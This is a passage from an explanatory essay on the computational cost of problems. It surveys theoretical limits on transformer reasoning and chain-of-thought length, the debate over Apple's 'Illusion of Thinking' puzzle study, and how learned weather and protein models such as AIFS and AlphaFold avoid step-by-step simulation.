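Theorists have already proposed replacements for the failed hypotheses. Gasarch suggested that 3SUM might need about n^1.5 steps and APSP about n^2.5, and joked that these bounds would last until AI found a slightly faster algorithm. There seems to be no strong reason for those exponents. SH assumes less than ETH did, but it too rests mainly on the fact that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

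Some newer results do limit particular methods. Majdoddin proved that certain simple relatives of Anthropic's algorithm can't reach 2^(n^(1−c)) steps for any c above zero, which refuting SH would require. Dias and Lima proved that one form of OpenAI's method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps on random formulas, for some constant c above zero. These proofs are better evidence than failed attempts, but they apply only to the methods they describe. Similarly, OpenAI multiplied matrices faster with polynomials despite the proven limit on the laser method.

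## How many steps a language model needs to reason through a problem

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes a roughly known amount of computation, so the compute a model spends on a question depends mostly on how many tokens it writes. Many models now write a *chain of thought* (intermediate text) before they answer. This lets them solve problems that they get wrong when they answer immediately. For a few such problems, theorists have proved how fast the chain must grow as the problem gets larger.

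### What one token costs

Most current language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers in which each token can use information from the tokens before it. A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learned in training. For each token it reads or writes, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about two FLOPs per parameter. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) measured 109,243,372,873 FLOPs when a model with about 3.2 billion parameters processed 17 tokens, or 6.4 billion per token. The total was the same whether the request was to explain renewable energy or to solve an equation.

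Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but activates 32 billion at a time, according to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). It needs about 64 billion FLOPs per token, instead of the two trillion it would need if it used every parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion.

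*Attention*, the mechanism that compares each token with the earlier ones, adds compute that grows with the length of the text. Suppose the model with 100 billion active parameters has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 10,000 numbers. Comparing a new token with one earlier token and copying information from it takes about four FLOPs per number in each layer, or 3.2 million in total. After 62,500 tokens, attention takes as many FLOPs per token as the rest of the model. Over a long chain, the total compute for attention grows with the square of the chain's length, though some models use forms of attention that need less.

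### Why answering at once limits a model

A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel within each layer, but it has to run the layers in order. An 80-layer model therefore does 80 sequential rounds of computation before it writes the next token, whether the question takes three dependent steps or three thousand. A longer question increases the FLOPs in a single pass without increasing its serial depth.

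In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to the circuit class **TC⁰**, provided the transformer stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision for a text of n tokens. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

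TC⁰ contains some fairly hard problems. Majority gates can count, so these circuits can multiply whole numbers, find the median of a list and determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Graph reachability (whether a route leads from one point of a network to another) is probably outside TC⁰. But this depends on a conjecture that was still unproved when *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relied on it.

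Tracking shuffled cups is another likely example. The task is to work out where each of five cups ends up, given a description of every shuffle. Going through the list in order takes one step per shuffle. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then repeatedly pairing the results, takes seven rounds for 128 shuffles. If each layer of a transformer did one such round, 80 layers would be enough for 2⁸⁰ shuffles, far more than any model could read. The TC⁰ result concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't prove that a real model must fail at this task at any practical length.

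Trained models fail much sooner. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible outcomes and up to 128 shuffles. Models that answered immediately did well only on short lists of shuffles, though adding layers let them handle longer ones. Models that wrote down the running arrangement after every shuffle solved lists of every length tested.

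Having too few layers is a more serious problem when nobody knows how to combine a problem's steps in pairs. For example, predicting Rule 110 from an arbitrary starting row is P-complete, so fast parallel methods for it probably don't exist.

### What a chain of thought adds

After writing a token, the model takes it as input and runs through all its layers again. A chain of 1,000 tokens therefore gives an 80-layer model 80,000 rounds in sequence instead of 80. Each pass can build on earlier results that the model has written down.

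Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in t steps with a chain of about t tokens. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To work out the next step, the transformer uses attention to find the last time the head visited the current square and reads the symbol it left there. Transformers with chains of polynomial length can therefore solve every problem in P. They can't solve any others, because generating a polynomial number of tokens takes only polynomial time.

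Short chains help much less than long ones. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer whose chain grows only like log n can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal gave evidence that some problems in P need chains longer than any fixed multiple of n. In *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026), Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues review these results and note that few lower bounds on chain length are known.

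These theorems establish what some transformer could do if its parameters had the right values, but training may not find those values. Theorists call what a transformer could do its *expressiveness*, which is much better understood than what it learns through training, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

He and colleagues studied how much trained models depend on the content of their chains. They proved that if a finished chain is replaced with filler or a restatement of the question, the model can do no better than a circuit of fixed depth. On the cup problem, their models' accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing. Erasing the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's sentences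 did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret than the cup results. Nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on the mathematics problems, and models that learned to answer after a chain of thought may do badly without one, even on questions they could have learned to answer directly.

### How long the chain has to be

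Amiri and colleagues proved minimum chain lengths for a simplified transformer with *hard attention*. Attention works through many small units called heads. In a real transformer, each head takes a weighted average over many earlier tokens, while a hard-attention head reads exactly one.

Their simplest result is about parity, the question of whether a string of N bits has an odd number of 1s. The obvious chain writes down the parity of the bits read so far. For 1011 it is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last digit is the answer. This takes N tokens, and Amiri and colleagues proved that no chain can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proof has three steps:

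1. Fix some of the input bits in advance, so that every value the model calculates from the input depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with N. This is possible because a head that reads only one position ignores all the others once a fixed bit has the highest score. One can do this and still leave, say, 90% of the bits free.
2. Go through the chain and fix the remaining bits that influence each token. With H heads in each of L layers, this takes at most c·H·L bits per token, or c·H·L·T bits for a chain of T tokens. The whole chain is then determined, and so is the answer.
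3. The parity of a string can't be determined while even one bit is free, because flipping that bit changes it. So c·H·L·T must be at least 0.9N, and T has to grow in proportion to N.

The constant makes this a weak guarantee for any particular input. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer has H·L = 5,120. Even if c were only 1, the proven minimum for a million bits would be just 176 tokens. Experiments suggest real chains have to be much longer. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left out some of the running parities. The models succeeded when they wrote down at least about every third one.

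The same method gives linear minimums for finding a median and for calculating the middle digit of a product. For graph reachability, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points, which is about the length of the list of links. A search that starts at one point and spreads outwards matches this minimum to within a constant factor.

All these bounds hold for the worst inputs and for hard attention. A transformer with ordinary attention can in principle determine parity without a chain, since the problem is in TC⁰. Trained transformers rarely manage this on long strings, because the answer depends on every bit and training has trouble finding parameters that make the output so sensitive. Amiri and colleagues' paper leaves open whether some other kind of transformer could learn to solve these problems with much shorter chains.

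Tomlinson and colleagues use a different simplification. They assume that wherever the text is cut in two, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of tokens can pass from the first part to the second while the model writes one token. Parity is easy under this assumption, because one bit can record whether the first part has an odd number of 1s. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is hard, because the count in the first part may need many bits. They proved that the chains for this majority problem and for reachability must both grow at least in proportion to the input.

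The two simplifications therefore give opposite results for parity. A single majority gate also solves the majority problem, so the bound for majority comes from the assumption about information flow, not from the limits of fixed-depth circuits. Neither bound holds for every possible transformer, but experiments support using them as estimates of what real models need.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested their theory on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which behaved much as predicted. They used majority, reachability and a matching problem, with inputs of up to 101 items and 500 instances of each size. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. On two of the three problems, accuracy was also almost perfect when the chain was limited to 200 words, so the model had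 been using more tokens than necessary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority problems and was right only about three quarters of the time.

The length of a model's chain of thought is therefore an upper bound on the number of steps a problem needs, and the problem often needs far fewer. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that in small transformers trained to imitate a search procedure, chain length was only loosely related to problem difficulty.

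Some minimum lengths for a chain of thought apply to every transformer. If one pass over n tokens takes about n² steps and every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) steps, the chain needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens, because a shorter chain would let the transformer solve the problem in fewer than t(n) steps. Deciding who wins from a position in n-by-n chess provably takes exponential time, so a chain that solves it must be exponentially long. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that this argument rarely gives a useful minimum for problems in P, because nobody has proved for most of them that t(n) is larger than n².

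### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Developers can spend more compute on a question by making the model larger, by sampling many answers at once or by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that for many important problems only longer chains will bring further progress. They object to the common practice of reporting compute as a single number of FLOPs. A thousand one-token answers to the same question take about as many FLOPs as one chain of a thousand tokens, but they have a thousandth of its serial depth.

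Liu and colleagues call a problem *inherently serial* if it lies outside NC, so no fast parallel method can solve it. They hypothesize that four kinds of problems are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making decisions in sequence, and answering mathematical questions. For moving bodies, they rely on constructions in which colliding billiard balls carry out the steps of any computer program.

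Under the hypothesis, a transformer that answers at once can't solve these problems in general, but one that writes a chain can, and so can a network that runs its layers repeatedly. *Diffusion models* produce an image or text by gradually removing noise. Liu and colleagues also proved that if each step uses a network in TC⁰, the whole process stays in TC⁰ however many steps it has.

The hypothesis assumes that P and NC are different, which hasn't been proven, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they call models "provably incapable" of these tasks. They also write that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, but P-completeness doesn't rule out moderate speed-ups. They concede that a problem can be serial in general while most instances that people care about have fast parallel solutions, or approximate solutions that are good enough. For example, billiard balls are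 hard to predict when they happen to form a computer, which is rare on real billiard tables.

Their point about FLOPs still holds despite these objections. Two systems can use the same total compute and differ greatly in what they can work out, so FLOPs alone don't fully describe the minimum a problem requires.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported a well-known experiment that seemed to show longer reasoning chains stop helping at a fairly low level of difficulty. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides.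 In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested language models on puzzles of increasing size. It took 25 samples from each model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for most models, and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero.

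| Puzzle | Size at which models failed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

The models also began to write shorter reasoning chains near the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a limit that more tokens don't remove.

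Within days, Lawsen (2025) raised two objections to the design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the solution for more than 12 or 13 disks. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures.

Both objections were correct, and the revised paper leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. But the objections don't explain the failures in the table, because the solution for eight disks fits in about 2,600 tokens and River Crossing with three pairs has a short solution. Lawsen suggested that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models usually made an illegal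 or wrong move long before the end, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing, with only solvable cases included, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which can take 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of moves work, so the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty.

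Small error rates account for part of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each token right with probability 99.9%, it gets all 310 tokens for five disks right 73% of the time, all 2,550 tokens for eight disks 8% of the time, and all 10,230 tokens for ten disks almost never. A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and got more than 100 moves right with ten, but failed before move 50 with twelve.

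Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that these errors can be controlled. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system discarded badly formatted or unusually long replies and repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes.

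With two candidate answers and a 0.1% chance of error per vote, the wrong answer wins such a vote about once in a billion steps. Over a million steps, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1%, whereas a perfect run without voting would be practically impossible. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The error rate of single calls hardly changed as the number of disks increased, which suggests that the earlier models struggled mainly with keeping track of a long solution.

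This success shows that eight disks was not a limit on transformers in general, but it doesn't show that a model can plan such a solution by itself, since Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. By December 2026 the models in Apple's tests were several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* covers nine puzzles and newer models such as GPT-5 Pro. It still uses Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the number of moves in which an error can occur.

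### Tasks that cost more than one pass

Sikka and Sikka reached a more sweeping conclusion than Apple's researchers did. They estimate that a transformer does about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They argue that if a task needs more operations than this, the model can only get it right by accident. Their theorem is that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, for some n smaller than N. They also apply this to AI agents and to agents that check one another's work.

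The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some tasks need more steps than one pass provides. But a model makes one pass for each token it writes, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a long enough chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including those that take n³ or n¹⁰⁰ steps.

Sikka and Sikka say in a closing paragraph that they don't believe reasoning models' extra tokens help. They argue that the basic operation is still limited, so a single step may be too complex for it. That is a problem only if nobody can divide the task into smaller steps, and every computer program divides a task this way. They also argue that models have too few tokens for many tasks. This is a fair practical objection, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and developers can raise the token budget. They accept that several models working together can do more than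 one model can, and it is hard to see why several passes by the same model couldn't also do more than one pass.

Two of Sikka and Sikka's examples fail for simpler reasons. One is matrix multiplication by the schoolbook method. Two 100-by-100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens. With d = 10,000, their formula gives 4 × 10¹² operations for one pass, about two million times as many as the schoolbook method needs. A model might still get the product wrong, but not because one pass has too few operations.

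Sikka and Sikka's other example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare. Bellman's method needs only about 420 million steps, which is 0.2% of the FLOPs a model with 100 billion active parameters uses for one token. In both examples, they treat the compute a familiar method uses as the minimum the problem requires.

The argument holds for tasks whose minimum compute is truly high, such as n-by-n chess, but no other machine can feasibly solve those tasks either.

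### Twenty disks, with and without a program

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks shows how much the choice of method matters. The solution has 1,048,575 moves, or about 10.5 million tokens at ten tokens per move. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, writing out every move takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

That figure leaves out attention. If the model kept the whole list in its context, attention with the 80 layers assumed above would add about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than 80 times as much. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by starting a new call for each move, but the voting required at least three calls per move, and the model had to process the instructions again in each one.

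A program can do the same job with a few million ordinary operations. In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Changing one number in the program makes it print the solution for 20 disks.

| Step | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes out every move, attention not counted | 10.5 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
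| Model writes a program | up to 5,000 | up to 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| Computer runs the program | none | a few million operations |

Using the program reduces the total compute about two thousandfold, and nearly all of the remaining compute goes to writing the program. It also saves time, because a processor runs sequential steps much faster than a model writes tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would take 29 hours to write out the moves, while the program finishes in well under a second.

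Any method that lists the solution has to print 1,048,575 moves, so the program is already close to the minimum for that task. There is a shortcut for finding a single move. The number of the disk that moves at step k is one more than the number of zeros at the end of k in binary. For example, 479,806 ends in one zero in binary, so disk 2 moves at that step. By this measure the puzzle is highly reducible, and a test that requires the full list of moves mostly measures how long a model can write without a mistake.

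Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs because they wanted to test reasoning. That choice suits their purpose, but it means that their results can't establish how much compute an AI system needs to solve a puzzle. They also doubt that a model that can't follow a simple procedure will use tools reliably on harder problems. This concern has some merit for problems without a well-known program, because a model must find a method before it can write the code, and finding the method may take far more tokens than writing the code.

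## Learned models that predict without simulating

A formula gives any single move in the Tower of Hanoi, but no known formula gives next week's weather or the shape of a protein, so forecasters and chemists have simulated air and molecules step by step. Neural networks trained on past cases now do parts of both jobs better than the simulations, with far less computation per prediction. These networks are a good test of Wolfram's claim that many natural processes have no shortcut.

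### Wolfram's experiments

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), Wolfram answers his own question with "inevitably and firmly no". He argues that the Principle of Computational Equivalence covers neural networks too, so none of them can systematically predict an irreducible process without simulating each step. Networks can still find pockets of reducibility. They may find some that people have missed, because a network can train on data that human senses don't detect, such as the motions of molecules.

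In an interview with Reason, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Wolfram similarly said that language had turned out to be easier to predict than people thought, while scientific problems run into irreducibility. His *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) applies the Principle to larger networks. The Principle implies that size adds nothing to computation in general beyond some low threshold. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (September 2026), he called modern AI "unquestionably useful" to mathematicians, mainly for connecting results from millions of papers.

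The simplest of several small experiments in the 2024 essay trained a network on part of a sine wave, a smooth curve like the motion of a weight on a spring, and then tested whether it could continue the wave. The network reproduced the part it had trained on but got the rest wrong, and longer training and larger networks didn't fix this. Irreducibility can't explain the failure, because a sine wave has a one-line formula. Wolfram expects that a network trained on many kinds of wave would succeed.

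Another network, with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, was trained to predict a cellular automaton using 32 million examples of patterns 64 cells wide. Given the top half of a pattern, it had to fill in the bottom half. It predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and after a small error, the rest of the prediction got worse.

Wolfram wanted to know whether the network could avoid the work of running the rule. Running a rule on 64 cells for 64 steps takes 4,096 cell updates, while this network does at least 800,000 multiplications. The network failed despite using far more arithmetic than direct simulation needs, so the experiment shows a limit on what training found, not the minimum compute the task requires. The network's error also dropped suddenly a few times during training, and Wolfram couldn't rule out further drops.

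Wolfram also tried the three-body problem, in which three masses attract one another by gravity. A network received the starting positions and velocities and had to produce the complete paths in one pass. It did fairly well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. Wolfram counted this as evidence that the problem is irreducible, and added that a success would have shown that it is reducible.

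One network's failure is weak evidence, especially since another had already done better on a narrower task. In 2020 Philip Breen and colleagues trained a network on three equal masses that start at rest in a plane. It predicted their paths accurately over a limited period, up to 100 million times faster than the high-precision solver that produced its training data. Wolfram acknowledged that better engineering might improve his own results and even change his conclusions.

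### How a network forecasts the weather

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture in each box change over a few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), with boxes about 9 km wide.

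In 2025 ECMWF also began issuing forecasts from a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It runs both as a single forecast and as an *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that together indicate how likely each outcome is. The ensemble version has 229 million parameters (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The network learned to predict a later state of the atmosphere from an earlier one. Most of its training examples came from the years 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ECMWF added its own more recent analyses.

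AIFS still moves forward in steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. But each step covers six hours, for which the IFS takes 48 steps of seven and a half minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes through the network. Predicting six hours at a time is an easier task than the one Wolfram set his three-body network, which had to produce the whole outcome at once.

### Accuracy, run time and energy

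Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that, for most variables, AIFS makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than those of the IFS in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, making them as good as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day later. Wolfram used "will it rain tomorrow?" as his example of a question that might have no shortcut. AIFS also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS does, but it tends to make the storms too weak. In May 2026 ECMWF added wave and snow-cover forecasts to AIFS, and these are also more accurate than the physical model's.

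According to ECMWF, the AIFS ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports a run time of under a minute on a single graphics processor.

Part of this saving comes from using a coarser grid. AIFS works with points 31 km apart, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The compute a physical model needs grows roughly with the cube of its horizontal resolution, because a finer grid has more boxes in both horizontal directions and needs shorter time steps. Running the IFS at 31 km instead of 9 km would therefore cut its compute by a factor of about 40, leaving a factor of about 25 that the coarser grid doesn't explain. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) also attributes much of the gap in compute to longer time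 steps and coarser grids. A physical model loses accuracy on a grid this coarse, but AIFS beats the 9 km model on most measures.

AIFS can't yet fully replace the IFS because each forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which ECMWF still produces by combining observations with its physical model. The energy comparison covers only the forecast and leaves out the initial estimate.

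### Record heat, heavy rain and long horizons

Early tests suggested that learned models fail when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by more.

These three models each make a single forecast, which affects how they handle extremes. GraphCast, for example, was trained to minimize squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so even a perfect model of this kind would not predict a record, despite the 50% chance of one. For this reason, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier result doesn't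 show that the models can't extrapolate.

In tests on weather from 2022, after the models' training data ended, four learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage on heat grew as records were broken by larger margins, but their advantage on wind shrank as the margins and lead times increased. The ranking of older single-forecast models can reverse depending on which dataset is treated as the truth.

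Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Between 39 and 45% of record temperatures in 2022 were higher than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble from Google. A standard statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9 to 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities.

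Learned models do worse on small, intense events. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that both ECMWF ensembles predicted too little rain, and that the learned one, AIFS, fell further short, probably because of its coarser grid. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports another weakness, at least in the models of that time.

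The advantage also shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. In Wessel and colleagues' tests of extreme heat, the learned ensembles' lead over the IFS fell from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14 and 18% at five days. Forecasting three or four weeks ahead remains very difficult even for ECMWF's physical model, because small errors in the starting state grow until they overwhelm the forecast.

Learned models face an additional problem in climate projection because future climates lie outside the historical record. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, cite this as one reason progress has been slower there than in weather forecasting. They also compared 159 physical climate models and found that error fell by only 13.5% each time compute doubled, so halving the error would take about 28 times as much compute.

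### When training pays for itself

A physical model computes each storm's development from its equations, even if it has already simulated many similar ones. Training a neural network stores patterns common to storms in its parameters, and every later forecast reuses them. The HashLife algorithm also reuses stored results, but only for blocks that match exactly, while a network can give good approximate answers for situations that resemble its training data.

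Training is therefore a one-off cost spread over all later uses, and the number of uses needed to recover it is:

break-even = training cost ÷ (cost of one simulation − cost of one learned prediction)

If training a network takes 10,000 units of compute, each simulation takes 101 and each learned prediction takes 1, the network uses less compute in total only after 100 predictions. Simulation is the better choice for someone who needs only 20.

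Learned weather models reach the break-even point quickly. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) reports that training FourCastNet, an early learned model, took about as much energy as one ten-day physical forecast with 50 ensemble members. If a learned forecast uses a thousandth of that energy, the break-even point is 1 ÷ 0.999, or just over one forecast, so the learned model saves energy overall from the second forecast.

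Colfescu and colleagues estimate that training took about 2,900 kWh for GraphCast and 62,000 kWh for Pangu-Weather. A five-day GraphCast forecast takes only about 0.0011 kWh, so nearly all the energy goes into training. They could not establish how much energy the comparable IFS forecast uses, because nobody has published a measurement. At four forecasts a day, GraphCast would save as much energy as its training used within a year if each physical forecast it replaces uses more than about 2 kWh. For Pangu-Weather, the threshold is about 42 kWh.

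Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimate that over a year of operation, learned models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physical model, even including training. If so, the energy saved by running a learned model offsets the energy used to train it within about 17 days at the low end of that range and about seven hours at the high end.

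These figures leave out failed designs and the production of the training data. ECMWF produced ERA5 by running a physical model through decades of past weather, so the learned models are fast partly because those simulations had already been run.

A trained network is itself a program, so any proved lower bound on the compute a problem requires also applies to the network. But nobody has proved such a bound for forecasting weather or predicting protein structure.

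### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually within a second. *Molecular dynamics* simulates this by calculating the forces on every atom and moving the atoms forward by about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time. Simulating a fold that lasts a millisecond therefore takes 500 billion steps. Anton, a supercomputer built for this purpose in 2008, could simulate about 16 microseconds a day for a typical small protein in water, so simulating a millisecond took two months. In 2011 its builders published simulations of 12 proteins folding, but all the proteins were small and folded unusually fast.

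DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error along the backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. It was trained on about 170,000 shapes that biologists had determined by experiment. Its input includes the sequences of related proteins from other species. Positions that change together across these sequences are probably close together in the folded protein, because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other.

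For a protein of 384 amino acids, the network needs about a minute on one graphics processor, plus the time to search for related sequences. Training took 128 processor cores about 11 days, or about 1,400 core-days. Simulating one millisecond on Anton's 512 chips took about 31,000 chip-days. The chips are too different for an exact comparison, but training took much less computation than one such simulation.

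AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without simulating the folding because a typical protein reaches the same shape from many starting positions, regardless of the exact path, much as a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. In Rule 30, by contrast, changing one starting cell can change the centre column from some step onward.

Complexity theory had seemed to give a reason for pessimism about predicting how proteins fold. In the *HP model*, a protein is a string of beads on a grid, each either H (water-repelling) or P (water-attracting). A fold's score is the number of pairs of H beads that are next to each other on the grid but not along the string, and the best fold has the highest score. The string HPPH scores 0 when straight and 1 when bent into a U, which brings its ends together. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic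 grid is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

That result concerns the worst strings, which the proof constructs to encode difficult puzzles, so it doesn't apply to AlphaFold's task. Living things mostly use proteins that fold quickly and reliably, since a protein that gets stuck is useless or harmful. If finding a natural protein's best shape were intractable, the molecule couldn't reliably reach it in a second either. AlphaFold also has information that the HP problem leaves out, such as related sequences, and it is allowed to return an approximate answer.

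Wolfram suspects that networks succeed with proteins partly because people judge the result by its general shape, much as they judge whether a picture shows a cat. This explanation seems to undervalue predictions that match experiments to within about an ångström. His other suggestion, that networks have found previously unknown regularities in proteins, fits the evidence better. He also shows examples where predictions for more complicated proteins match experiments less well, and he doubts that networks would do well on random sequences.

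AlphaFold 2 depended on resemblance to known proteins, and its accuracy dropped considerably when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also predicts a protein's shape but not its motion, so chemists still run molecular dynamics simulations to find out how a protein moves or how a drug enters it.

### What a learned shortcut gives up

A learned model gives approximate answers, which matters little in weather forecasting because the starting measurements are inexact anyway. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* found that running such models with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones reduces forecast skill only negligibly. An approximate answer would be useless for a task like computing a decryption key, where the key fails if one bit is wrong.

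Physical models also have their laws built in, while a network only learns to reproduce its training data. According to Lang and Magnusson, the first AIFS ensemble produced faint rain over deserts and, beyond day seven, occasional false cold spells around the Red Sea. In the second version, ECMWF added limits that rule out impossible values such as negative rainfall, but these don't guarantee a correct forecast.

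A change in the inputs can make a network's forecasts worse even in ordinary weather. In 2025 AIFS produced blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF (2026) calls "Rain Pox". One cause was a change to the soil moisture values in a new version of the IFS, which supplies AIFS's starting conditions. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a version released that August to correct a precipitation fault. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that AIFS lost some skill, most of all in the Arctic, when ECMWF upgraded the IFS again in 2026. It still generally predicted Arctic temperatures better than the IFS did. Keeping a network reliable may therefore require repeated retraining, and the break-even formula has to include that compute.

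### Were these systems reducible all along?

Wolfram can reply that weather and proteins were reducible in the ways people care about. This is true almost by definition, since a program that quickly answers a question well is a shortcut for that question. It also fits the 2024 essay, which allowed that some aspects of the weather might be quite predictable.

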